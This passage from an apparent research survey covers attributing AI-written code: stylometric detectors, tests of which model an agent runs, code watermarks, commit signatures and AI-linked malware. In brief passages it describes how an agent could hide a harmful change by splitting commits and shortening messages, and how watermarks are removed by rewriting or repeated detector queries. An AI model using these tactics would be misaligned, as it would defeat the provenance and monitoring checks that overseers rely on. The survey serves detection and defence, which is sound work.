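Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over an open-source media player. A contributor submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The commits had no agent signature, and the contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion.

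Based on the published error rates, a flag from the most precise detector multiplies the odds that an agent made a commit by about eight. That raises the probability from the average share of 5.9% to 33%. If the maintainer thought the chance was 50%, a flag would seem to raise it to about 89%.

But the second calculation probably counts the same evidence twice. The detectors rely heavily on long messages and large changes, and a maintainer who sees 8,770 new lines is likely to be suspicious for the same reason. The flag adds much less if it only reflects what the maintainer already noticed. The rates also apply to single commits, not to a whole pull request like the one in dispute.

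Better detection of a model's style might not settle the dispute either. The two sides disagreed about how much of the work the contributor had done, which a detector trained to separate "agent" from "human" doesn't measure. Many autocompletion tools use language models, so the contributor's account could be true even if a model had written much of the code.

Brethorst (2025), writing for the Open Transit Software Foundation, says the project may close any pull request that looks AI-generated and won't debate whether it is. Contributors may use AI tools, but they must be able to explain every part of their code. Brethorst also asks them to delete redundant comments and shorten wordy variable names. Jellyfin, an open-source media server, forbids contributors to use language models to write the text of a pull request. Following these rules removes much of the evidence that detectors depend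 on, even if an agent wrote all the code.

### Choosing what to review

A team that can't review every change could start with those most likely to be an agent's. Of the 1% of commits that Horikawa and colleagues' 32-feature detector ranked highest, 31.6% were by agents. At that rate, a team reviewing the 100 highest-ranked commits out of 10,000 would find about 32 by agents, compared with six in a random sample of 100. That is useful for spot checks, but it would leave about 95% of the agents' commits unreviewed.

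Agent authorship is also only a rough guide to risk. A team worried about security flaws would usually do better to start with changes to code that handles passwords, payments or permissions, whoever made them. An agent trying to hide a harmful change could write a short message and split the work into small commits, which would remove the two strongest signs of its involvement.

Finding undisclosed use is harder to evaluate because nobody knows which contributions actually involved agents. Ghaleb partly solved this problem using AIDev, which labels 6,618 pull requests as human because they came from people's accounts, although 334 of them (5.0%) contained explicit signs of an agent. Ghaleb removed such signs from the text and trained a detector on the rest. It gave 87 of the pull requests labelled human a probability above 0.9 of being an agent's, and 34 of those (39.1%) had originally contained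 an explicit sign. The detector had evidently found real agent use from style alone, but this result doesn't show how many of the other 53 pull requests were also by agents.

A researcher could use such a detector to check a dataset for wrong labels, with a person reading the highest-ranked cases. Using it to estimate how much agents contribute to a project would be riskier. For example, the fixed detector that caught at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits would have greatly underestimated how much Claude Code was used. These detectors are also trained on data from users who left the signatures on, and someone who turns signatures off to hide an agent may well rewrite the messages too.

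### Comparing an account with its past

A style check can also help when the name on a commit is wrong. If an attacker steals a developer's password, the attacker's commits appear under the developer's name, and access controls treat them as legitimate. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (Ravich and Fire, 2026) tests whether the style of the commits can reveal the change of author.

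They used 398,505 commits to the Linux kernel by 4,474 developers over 21 years. After removing email addresses, sign-off lines and links, they trained the encoder UniXcoder to give similar vectors to commits by the same person. They tested it on pairs of commits by developers who were absent from the training data:

| Evidence | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Code change only | 0.907 |
| Message only | 0.931 |
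| Both | 0.932 |

The code is much more informative here than in the search for agents. One reason may be that kernel developers tend to stay in one part of the project, so the encoder can partly recognise the subject of their work. Ravich and Fire acknowledge they controlled for this only roughly.

Their monitoring tool compares each new commit with earlier ones from the same account and ranks the commits by how unusual they are. It relies on the message for small changes and on the code for large ones. They tried it on two real attacks without retraining it:

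- In 2021, attackers added two commits with a hidden backdoor to the programming language PHP, under the names of two maintainers. Out of 26,680 commits by the project's maintainers, the tool ranked 274 legitimate ones above the second forgery.
- In the 2026 ForceMemo campaign, attackers used stolen accounts to insert malicious code into hundreds of Python projects. Ravich and Fire studied 62 forged commits in 40 of these projects, but only 28 came from accounts with enough history to compare. In the typical case, a reviewer would have had to read one legitimate commit before reaching the forgery. In the worst case it was 126, or 42% of the list.

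These results are promising for a tool that prioritizes what a person reads. But neither attack seems to have involved careful imitation of the victim's style, and an attacker could quite easily copy the tone of a maintainer's public commit messages. The PHP test also had only two forgeries.

The same check might reveal that an agent had started working through a developer's account, since a jump from 10-word to 73-word messages would stand out. Nobody seems to have tested this. Ravich and Fire didn't try to identify AI-assisted commits in their data, and say that the effect of such commits on their method is unknown. A developer who openly adopts an agent would probably trigger false alarms at first. If all the maintainers of a project then used the same agent, their commits could become so similar that the check would no longer detect a stolen account.

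### Checking which model is running

A company may record that its agent runs one model while the service it pays for supplies another, perhaps a cheaper one. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIDAR, a test for such substitutions that uses the actions an agent takes while working. A finished commit mostly doesn't show these actions.

LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

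1. Fix a bug, with or without an explicit instruction to run the tests afterwards.
2. Run the tests and fix a bug. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
3. Change a function according to a specification. In one version, an existing test contradicts the specification.

LIDAR records whether the agent checks its work, how it reacts to the failure, and which commands it uses and in what order. This gives 272 numbers for each set of six runs. LIDAR compares these numbers with those from earlier runs by known models and picks the model that fits best.

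With 24 candidates, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, LIDAR identified the correct model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. It was less accurate in an open set, where some samples came from unknown models. It correctly identified and accepted 71% to 76% of samples from known models, and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from the unknown models. One suspicious result would therefore be enough to justify running the tasks again, but not to accuse the supplier.

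An operator also needs reference runs for every model in the same harness, since the harness affects what an agent does. Wang and colleagues used 90 reference runs per model. They didn't test agents that switch between models during a task, or suppliers that make one model imitate another.

An agent's behaviour during ordinary work may also be enough to identify it. Badertdinov and Golubev profiled 111 combinations of model, harness and settings using eight measures of behaviour, such as the share of actions spent reading files. They computed separate profiles for each half of a set of 413 repositories. Matching profiles across the halves identified the right combination 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. They caution that the combinations hadn't all worked on the same tasks, which may have made the matching easier.

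An agent's behaviour can change even when its model stays the same. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks, from medium to the highest level, its average number of actions per task rose from 24.2 to 43.4. An operator who sees such a jump should check the settings and harness version before suspecting that the supplier has switched models.

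### When the operator's logs are enough

Companies that run their own agents usually don't need these methods to find out who made a change. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot's coding agent is recorded as the author of its commits, and the person who set the task is recorded as co-author. Each commit message also links to the full session log, where a reviewer can see why Copilot made the change, which analyzing style can't show.

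Safety monitoring of a company's own agents normally starts from such logs. When a monitor reads an agent's actions as they happen, the company already knows which agent it is, so guessing from the style of the finished commit would add nothing. If agents make most of the commits, nearly all of a detector's flags would be correct, but the company would learn little from them.

The logs may not show which model an outside supplier used, since they usually repeat the name the supplier gave. A test like LIDAR can check whether that name is correct. Someone may also have altered or deleted the logs, unless the company stores them in a way that prevents tampering.

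The logs also don't cover work that bypasses the company's systems, such as a contractor's pull request or code an employee produced with an agent on a private account. A detector can help the company decide which of these changes to ask about first. But at the precision Horikawa and colleagues measured, most of the people asked would not have used an agent.

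## Watermarks and recorded authorship

Stylometry identifies who wrote code from the author's incidental habits. A model's provider or an agent's maker can also deliberately make the author identifiable, by hiding a watermark in the code or keeping a record of who wrote it.

### A bias toward secret tokens

The best-known kind of watermark works because a language model often has several acceptable tokens to choose from. Before the model chooses each token, the provider's software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. It then raises the probability of every green token. The provider can later use the key to recreate the division at every position and count the green tokens, which a reader without the key can't identify.

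Suppose green tokens make up a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and a text of T tokens contains G green ones. Without a watermark, about γT tokens should be green by chance. The test statistic is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, so z is how many standard deviations the count is above the value expected by chance. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 100 tokens should contain 25 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 4.33. If 40 are green, z is 15 / 4.33, or 3.46. That passes a threshold of 3, which about 0.3% of unmarked texts of this length would reach.

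The score grows with the square root of the length. If 40% of the tokens are green, the results are:

| Tokens | Green by chance | Green found | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25 | 10 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 25 | 40 | 3.46 |
| 400 | 100 | 160 | 6.93 |

A provider can give each model its own key and test a file against all of them. With 100 keys and a threshold of 3, an unmarked file would have about a 24% chance of matching at least one. Keeping that chance near 0.3% would require a threshold of roughly 4, and marked files would need to be longer to reach it.

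### Why code carries a weaker mark

The bias toward green tokens has little effect where one token is almost certain. One common setting multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If a model is equally likely to name a variable "total" or "sum", and only "total" is green, the probability of "total" rises from 50% to 88%. If the syntax instead requires a closing bracket, which has a probability of 99% and happens to be red, and all the alternatives are green, their combined probability rises only from 1% to about 7%. Such a position adds little evidence of the watermark, and a wrong token there can break the program.

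Code has many such positions because it uses keywords and brackets and must repeat each name exactly. Two methods designed for code therefore skip some tokens. SWEET applies the bias only where the model is uncertain, and STONE leaves out tokens that are critical to the syntax. This protects the program but leaves fewer tokens to count. Even so, *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that programs with a SWEET watermark passed their tests less often than unmarked ones, especially on difficult exercises.

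Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024) found in *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* that the mark is weak in short functions. They tested Python functions written by two small Llama models, averaging about 100 tokens each. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 3, the test recognised fewer than 30% of the marked functions. Testing three functions together raised this to over 70%. The researchers then made five random edits of one kind to the marked code without changing what the code did. The table shows how much of Llama-7B's code the test still recognised.

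| Edit | Green list changes with each token | Same green list throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Rename a variable | 57% | 20% |
| Insert a print statement | 58% | 32% |
| Insert code that never runs | 38% | 1% |
| Wrap a statement in error handling | 22% | 11% |

The fixed list did worse here, although other researchers had proposed it because it withstands edits to prose. False positives rose to 6% in two of the tests, far above the 0.3% that the formula predicts. The small sample may explain this, but so may the formula's assumption that tokens are independent, since the inserted statements repeated much the same tokens five times.

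Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, found similar results for unedited code when they tested STONE on solutions to short exercises, after correcting three errors in STONE's published code. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 42.8% of the marked solutions. Renaming up to eight variables lowered this to 39.5%, a much smaller drop than light editing caused in the 2024 tests.

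### Marks added after generation

A provider can also mark a program once the model has finished it. The method that Choi and colleagues propose needs no access to the model and no training. It rewrites the program so that its names and expressions spell out a 24-bit identifier, such as "gpt4", with six bits per character. Each variable carries two bits in its naming convention: 00 for snake_case, 01 for camelCase, 10 for PascalCase and 11 for ALL_CAPS. Eight pairs of equivalent Python patterns carry one bit each time they occur. Take these two lines:

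```python
if item_count < max_size:
    item_count = item_count + 1
```

The tool could turn them into:

```python
if MAX_SIZE > itemCount:
    itemCount += 1
```

The two names now carry 01 and 11, and the reversed comparison and the shortened assignment carry 1 each, six bits in total. The tool adds at least eight check bits to the 24-bit identifier and uses a secret key to decide which place in the file holds which bit. If the file has room, the tool stores each bit several times. The detector takes a majority vote on each bit and uses the check bits to resolve ties.

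Choi and colleagues tested 1,750 Python files. People wrote 1,250 of them, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 wrote the other 500. The detector recovered the identifier from every marked file and found none in the unmarked versions. The researchers calculated a false positive rate of 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. A test on 1,750 files can't confirm such a low rate, since zero errors would also be unsurprising at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that unmarked code contains random bits, but most Python programmers use snake_case, which the detector reads as zeros. An identifier made up mostly of zeros would therefore be a poor choice.

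Longer files withstand more editing because they hold more copies of each bit. The next table shows how often the detector recovered the identifier with eight check bits.

| Edit | Small files (42 lines on average) | GPT-4.1's files (109 lines) | Large files (463 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rename 4 variables | 98.4% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Rename 8 variables | 1.6% | 58.8% | 99.6% |
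| Change the direction of all comparisons | 76.0% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Change the order of all operands | 41.6% | 78.8% | 81.6% |

Reformatting the code does not damage the watermark, because the detector works on the syntax tree. But a team that enforces one naming convention would erase every bit stored in the names. Even without such a rule, a file that mixes four naming conventions is easy to notice.

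The method may also change what a program does. Choi and colleagues checked that the marked files still parse, which doesn't show that they still give the right answers. Swapping the operands of a plus sign doesn't change the result for numbers, but it turns "ab" into "ba" when the operands are strings, and in Python a tool can't always tell whether they are numbers or strings.

### Rewriting by another model

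Choi and colleagues also asked five models to refactor 250 marked files without changing their behaviour. GPT-4.1 removed the identifier from every file, and three other capable models left it in at most 1.6% of files. GPT-3.5-turbo left it in 32.8%, because it often kept some names unchanged.

The researchers prove that no mark made only of names and syntax can survive a rewriter whose output depends solely on what the program does. Real models also take the original text as input and may keep part of it. Park and colleagues found that rewrites retained much of the original's structure, so the proof doesn't rule out a mark partly surviving a rewrite by a real model.

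*RoCoMark* describes a watermark designed to survive rewriting by a language model. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to hide four bits in a program's names and syntax and to recover them after a model had rewritten the code. Between rounds of training, the rewriting model improved its own prompts. They tested the watermark on rewrites by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the average ROC AUC was 0.742. On rewrites by MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the detector recognised 46.4% of marked programs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of unmarked ones. Two older methods recognised 40.6% and 36.2% of marked programs. At *RoCoMark*'s rates, a match would raise the probability that a provider was the source of a file from 20% to about 71%.

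A four-bit watermark can distinguish only 16 sources, and random bits would match a given source 6.25% of the time. But *RoCoMark* preserves behaviour well, and more than 99.7% of the marked programs still pass their tests.

### Which marks could survive a compiler

Neither Choi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested compiled programs, but it is possible to predict what a compiler would do to each kind of mark. For an optimised and stripped C program, the likely results are:

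| Where the mark is | After compilation |
|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in the code | Gone |
| Choice of tokens inside strings | Mostly kept, but usually too few to test |
| Naming conventions | Gone |
| Equivalent patterns, such as a < b and b > a | Mostly gone, because both forms usually give the same instructions |
| Order of the fields in a data structure | Often kept, as distances in memory |
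| Choice of algorithm or library function | Mostly kept |

Python is an exception, since its bytecode keeps variable names and usually distinguishes the paired patterns. A mark for compiled C would have to use the last two rows. Four fields can be arranged in 24 orders, enough to encode four bits. But the provider would have to plan the program around the mark, and an investigator would have to work out which field is which.

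### Trailers, signatures and logs

The simplest way to record authorship directly is a commit trailer, a labelled line such as "Co-Authored-By" at the end of a commit message. It works only if the agent's maker adds it and the user leaves it in place. Claude Code's users can replace its trailer with any text, and a company's administrators can turn off Cursor's, as Horikawa and colleagues note. Trailers are also easy to forge, because anyone can type one.

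A project can set its own rules, but these depend on contributors' honesty. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page at first called for an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and the model's version. In July 2026, a patch on the kernel mailing list, *coding-assistants* (2026), shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM". Christian Brauner, who proposed the change, argued that the shorter line would still alert reviewers to take special care while avoiding "this slew of metadata". The kernel's records therefore no longer have to show which model helped. The kernel's rules also forbid agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can legally certify that a contribution meets the licensing rules.

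A signed commit is much harder to forge. The agent's operator uses a private key to compute a signature from the commit's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the commit. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), Copilot's cloud agent now signs every commit, and GitHub marks these commits as "Verified". Before that, the agent couldn't work in repositories that require signatures.

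The signature shows that the commit came from the agent's service, but not which model was running or whether the agent copied the code from elsewhere. It also covers only that exact commit, so if a project combines several commits into one when it merges them, the new commit won't have the agent's signature.

The operator's logs contain the most detail. GitHub says Copilot's session logs show the agent's internal reasoning and the tools it used to make and check its changes. An outside investigator can use such logs only if the operator has kept them and is willing to share them.

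A compiled program contains none of these records. A company can still link each executable to them by storing the file's cryptographic hash with the commit it was built from. An investigator who finds the executable can then compute its hash and look up the commit, but the hash won't match if even one byte of the file has changed.

### What a missing record proves

A missing trailer is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. Suppose agents make 50 of a project's 100 commits and 80% of those 50 carry a trailer. Then 60 commits have no trailer, and agents made 10 of them (17%). If only 30% of the agents' commits carry a trailer, 85 commits have none, and agents made 35 of them (41%). The project can't learn what percentage of agents' commits carry a trailer by counting trailers.

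A missing record is stronger evidence when the logging is complete by design. If a company's agents can commit only through a service that logs every session, a commit without a logged session didn't come from that service. It could still contain code from a private chatbot account.

### The EU's marking duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that people can detect that AI generated or altered them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exclude source code from this duty, along with comments integral to the code, database queries and configuration files. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception and doesn't target content unrelated to that aim.

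The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, or on 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. In *Part 1* (2026), a commentary on the draft, the law firm William Fry suggests that the exclusion for code probably doesn't cover separate documentation and explanations. A chatbot might therefore have to mark its explanation of a function but not the function itself. Even where the duty applies, the mark only has to show that AI was involved, not which model was used.

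### Compared with stylometry

| Method | Who must cooperate | False matches | After editing | In a stripped C program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometry | Nobody | Known only from tests on similar code | Often works after light edits, poorly after a rewrite | Not tested for language models |
| Token watermark | Whoever runs the model | Calculable in advance | Weaker, sometimes undetectable | Gone |
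| Mark in names and patterns | Whoever delivers the code | Calculable in advance | Survives light edits in long files, rarely a rewrite | Mostly gone |
| Commit trailer | The agent's maker and the user | Anyone can forge one | Still describes the original commit | Absent |
| Signed commit | The agent's operator | Forgery requires the key | Valid only for the original commit | Absent |
| Operator's log | The agent's operator | Depends on who can alter the log | Still describes the original session | Absent |

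The main advantage of a watermark over stylometry is that its false positive rate follows, in principle, from the random key, so the rate also holds for code written by people and models that nobody has tested. A stylometric classifier has no such guarantee, and a new model with a familiar style can raise its error rate without anyone noticing. In practice, repeated tokens and common naming habits weaken the watermark's guarantee, so a provider should measure the false positive rate on a large sample of unmarked code.

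The guarantee covers false matches that occur by chance, but not those that someone creates deliberately. Someone could ask a watermarked model for a harmless function and then add a malicious line by hand. The watermark would probably survive, and the whole function would appear to be the model's work.

Public access to a detector also makes the mark easier to remove. Choi and colleagues point out that a user could change a file one place at a time, checking the detector after each change, until it no longer finds the mark. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of places that can hold a mark, so a short file would take few. They recommend that providers keep the detector private and limit queries, but an investigator then has to rely on the provider's answer.

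Guo and colleagues note in *Code Fingerprints* that watermarking requires accessing or changing the generation process, while stylometry needs only the code. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the watermark and keep no logs, in which case an investigator has only the code's style as evidence.

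## Attribution in malware investigations

Someone who writes malware with a language model has every reason to remove watermarks and commit trailers, so investigators depend mostly on what the author left behind by mistake. They may want to know whether a model wrote any of the code, which model it was and who was using it. Each question needs different evidence:

| Question | Best evidence | How it can mislead |
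|---|---|---|
| Did a model write any of the code? | Leftovers from a chat, such as an example server name that nobody replaced | People also copy example code |
| Which model wrote it? | The attacker's prompt history or the provider's logs | A file can mention a model that had no part in writing it |
| Who used the model? | Records of the account, its payments and its network addresses | The account may be stolen |

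### A script from a real intrusion

On 3 June 2026, an attacker logged in to an organisation's Windows server with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. The security firm Huntress investigated the attack and analyses it in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, published on 8 July according to Mascellino's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (2026).

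The attacker used PowerShell, a Windows scripting language that runs directly from source text. Windows logged that text as the script ran, so Huntress could reconstruct the whole file, including its comments and names. Investigators of compiled malware rarely have this much evidence.

Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated" and bases this on five signs. The last column of the table gives other possible explanations.

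| Sign | Huntress's explanation | How a person could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The title "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" | The attacker pasted error messages into a chat until the model supplied a working version | People also use titles like this when they share a repaired script |
| A placeholder where the name of a real server should be | The model gave an example name and the attacker didn't replace it | Tutorials and shared scripts contain placeholders too |
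| Five ways of finding the network's main server | A model that is told the search must not fail will list every method it knows | A programmer may add another method after each failure |
| Text in four colours | Models try to make output look helpful | Many people like readable output, and Huntress's own analyst admits to this |
| A formatted web page summarising the results | The model added it without being asked | A script written for network administrators might well include one |

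A placeholder name left in malware is good evidence that the attacker didn't write that line, but weaker evidence that a model did. Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. Kaye still finds placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass" in malware and takes them as a sign that the author used example code from the internet. A model may have supplied the example, or the author may have copied it by hand, as malware authors did before chatbots.

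Together, the five signs make it likely that a model wrote the script. "Undeniably" is too strong, because Huntress doesn't check how often human-written scripts have the same features.

The signs also tend to occur together. Suppose that redundant methods, coloured text and a formatted report are each four times as common in machine-written scripts as in human-written ones. Finding all three would multiply the odds of a machine author by 64 if they were independent, but by only four if they always occurred together, for instance because every polished administration script has all three. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

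Researchers could measure how often human-written scripts show signs of language model authorship by counting those signs in PowerShell scripts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The choice of scripts would affect the result. Kaye considers comments that describe every function good practice in ordinary software, but out of character for a malware author. Such comments should therefore be stronger evidence of a language model in malware than in a company's code base, unless the attacker adapted a script that someone wrote for legitimate use.

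### Leftovers from a conversation

Other cases contain signs that are harder to explain without a model. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Prompt-to-Pwn* describes malware with comments that award points to parts of the program, such as "+5 POINTS". These comments serve no purpose in the code, and the researchers connect them to a game the attacker was playing with the model through prompts. This malware also had the redundancy that Huntress noticed, with six ways of obtaining one tool.

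The security firm Arctic Wolf found malicious code containing the web-search citation markers that a chatbot adds when it bases an answer on web pages. It also found samples that could not run because a model had hallucinated parts of them. A person has little reason to write either, so they are better evidence that a model wrote the code than tidy comments or coloured text.

An attacker can easily delete all of these leftovers, though, and one who reads the code before using it probably will. Investigators can therefore learn more from the published cases about careless attackers than about careful ones.

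In compiled malware, which has no comments, Kaye looks for log messages that share one structure, have good spelling and grammar, or contain emojis. Obfuscation makes attribution harder still, and Kaye says it is not easy to tell whether a human or a model devised a custom method of hiding code.

SecurityBuzz reports that the security company Ontinue found features in the compiled code of VoidLink, a malware framework for cloud servers, that it considers consistent with machine-assisted coding. An experienced programmer's code may also have such features. Kaye mentions VoidLink as an example of malware written entirely by a model, but hasn't knowingly reverse-engineered any such program in their current job.

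### How common AI-linked malware is

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected the samples from the company's analysis service, published research and VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files.

The 405 samples were not all written by models, because the criteria were deliberately broad. A sample qualified if AI was a working part of the malware, a feature of how attackers delivered it, or just part of its branding. Even a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency qualified if its filename contained "ChatGPT".

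Only 12 of them (3.0%) appeared on customers' computers. Unit 42 sorts the rest into demonstrations by researchers, files that organisations used to test their defences, and conventional malware disguised as an AI product. Many of the demonstrations could not have attacked anyone as written, because their settings pointed to the user's own machine or to private networks.

The 12 samples also have very different links to AI:

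| Malware | Samples | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a model wrote part of the code |
| Recipe Lister | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write delivery code of this kind |
| Rhadamanthys stealer | 1 | Attackers delivered it through a chain of programs that involved AI |
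| A malicious Windows library | 1 | It arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of files has eight, which is the number needed to reach the total of 12. FunkSec is the only entry for which the report cites a judgement that a model wrote code in the malware itself. Unit 42 dates the variants to a six-day period in January 2025 and thinks this pace suggests help from a model. This is weak evidence, because the variants share a code base and a person can change a few lines and recompile a program several times a day.

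The 3.0% is also a poor estimate of how much AI-linked malware attackers use. It covers one company's customers, and the records of their computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025, more than a year before the report came out, so the 12 could not include malware that first appeared later. Counting samples also hides how widely each one spread. Recipe Lister alone turned up at more than 50 organisations. The 405 also exclude any malware that a model helped to write without leaving a recognisable sign.

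In August 2026, Kaspersky, another security company, also described AI as a growing influence on malware. According to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026), Kaspersky's experts think models can generate substantial portions of a malicious program. Their examples are FunkSec and Revenge Hotels, a 2025 campaign in which attackers used models to write parts of the code that infected computers and downloaded further malware. The article does not include a count of AI-written samples. Both companies rely on FunkSec, so their reports are not two independent confirmations of a trend.

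### Malware that calls a model

Some malware sends requests to a language model while it runs, so it must contain or obtain a prompt, the address of a model service and a key to an account. An analyst who finds these can identify the service without judging the code's style.

*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit for finding such malware, developed at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group. CAIRN searches information that analysis services have already extracted from files, so its user doesn't have to download or run the malware. It has up to 24 search filters. One looks for the addresses of providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and another looks for software that runs a model on the infected computer.

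CAIRN then sorts its findings into three tiers:

1. The file contains something related to AI, such as a provider's address.
2. The combination of findings suggests that the malware uses AI for a particular purpose.
3. The file matches the known features of a named malware family.

A match at the first tier proves little, because a legitimate chatbot app also contains a provider's address. The beginning of an access key can be ambiguous too. CAIRN's definition of AI-integrated malware includes programs that steal credentials for AI services, and these may contain the pattern of a key because they search for keys, not because they use one. "Family" in the third tier means a group of related malicious programs, so a match at that tier doesn't show which family of language models wrote the malware.

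Talos used CAIRN to discover CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that the program can ask models from up to four providers (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google Gemini) what to do next. Each model votes, and the program takes the action with the most votes. DeepSeek's vote decides a tie, according to *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (Decipher, 2026).

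The evidence about these four providers is direct, but the evidence that the program ever worked is incomplete. The publicly circulating version had placeholders instead of access keys, so Talos could not observe the whole process. Talos also has not confirmed that anyone used CLOSEDQUORUM against a real target. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reports that Talos has since found another AI-integrated framework for controlling malware that was in real use.

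Direct evidence can identify the exact model as well as the provider. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* examines LAMEHUG, malware that queried Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face to generate Windows commands. The model name in the malware's code gives the maker, version, size and type of fine-tuning, whereas identifying just the model family would be a good result for a style classifier.

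A program can also mention a model without really using it. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which Unit 42 found a password stealer with code for calling OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The feature didn't work, and Unit 42 called it "AI theater".

### Which model wrote the malware

The model that a piece of malware calls is not necessarily the one that wrote it. CLOSEDQUORUM's list of providers shows where the program would send its requests, but the developer could have written the program by hand or with a model from a provider not on the list. To find out which model wrote a program, an investigator needs evidence from when it was written.

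The best evidence is a record of the conversation. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes how Talos studied material that hackers had accidentally exposed online, including prompt histories from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. A history that contains code later used in an attack identifies the tool that produced the code and shows what the attacker asked for. It may not identify the model, since Cursor, for instance, can run models from several companies.

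Fragments of a conversation can help when the full record is missing. Arctic Wolf cites filenames derived from DeepSeek, and the citation markers, as signs that distinct groups of attackers have adopted AI. It reports that DeepSeek's R1 model had an outsized influence on the malware in its analysis, and attributes this partly to R1's low cost and built-in web search. But filenames are easy to choose, and the miners Unit 42 described had "ChatGPT" in their filenames only to attract victims. A citation marker is less likely to be bait, though several chatbots cite web pages and the format may not be unique to one of them.

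Without such leftovers, an investigator has only style to go on. A PowerShell script from an attack is much harder to attribute than the programs in published tests, because the attacker may have edited it and the model that wrote it may not be among the candidates. Huntress does not name a model, which is sensible given its evidence.

The odd title might be more useful for attribution than any measurement of style. If the script came from a commercial chatbot and the provider had kept the conversation, the provider could search its logs for the exact title. A match would identify both the model and the account without a classifier.

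### From a model to a person

Identifying a popular model narrows the suspects only to the people who can use it, which may mean millions. An account is much more specific. A provider may know its email address, payment details, network addresses and times of use, and may have kept the prompts. For malware that contains a working access key, an investigation could proceed as follows:

1. The analyst recovers the key and asks the provider to preserve the records of the account it belongs to.
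2. The provider checks whether the account sent requests like those in the malware, at times that fit the attack.
3. Investigators use the payment and network records to look for the person who controlled the account.
4. They compare that person with other evidence, such as seized computers or the destination of stolen money.

Any of these steps can fail. The key may belong to a victim, since attackers steal credentials for AI services, and the network address may lead to a computer the attacker had taken over. Even if the account is the attacker's, its records may show only a false name and a hard-to-trace payment.

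The company that holds the records may not be the one that made the model. Alibaba makes Qwen, but LAMEHUG sent its requests through Hugging Face, so an investigator who identified the model and asked Alibaba for logs might have found nothing. If an attacker runs an open model on their own computer, no outside company has records of its use.

Malware that relies on a commercial model may also deprive investigators of evidence they would normally have. Attackers usually send instructions from their own server, whose domain names and network addresses can help connect one attack with another. CLOSEDQUORUM would instead contact services that thousands of legitimate applications use every day, according to Fetterman, quoted in Decipher. An access key could replace some of the lost evidence, because every request needs one. Fetterman found that the developer inserted credentials into development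 versions of CLOSEDQUORUM when compiling them, but the public version had only placeholders, so how much an investigator can learn depends on which copy they find.

Talos used traces in CLOSEDQUORUM to connect its developer to criminal-forum posts about credit-card fraud dating back to 2025. But it could not determine who created the program, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). A forum account may tie several activities to one pseudonym without revealing the person behind it.

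The developer of a program and the person who attacks with it may also be different people. Criminals buy, rent and steal each other's tools, so even fully identifying the developer would not establish who broke into a particular network.

### Attributing malware to groups

Analysts more often try to attribute malware to a group than to a named person. Researchers who want to automate this need reliably labeled malware, which is hard to get because malware authors hide their identities. Gray and colleagues published information on 15,660 malware samples linked to 164 groups.

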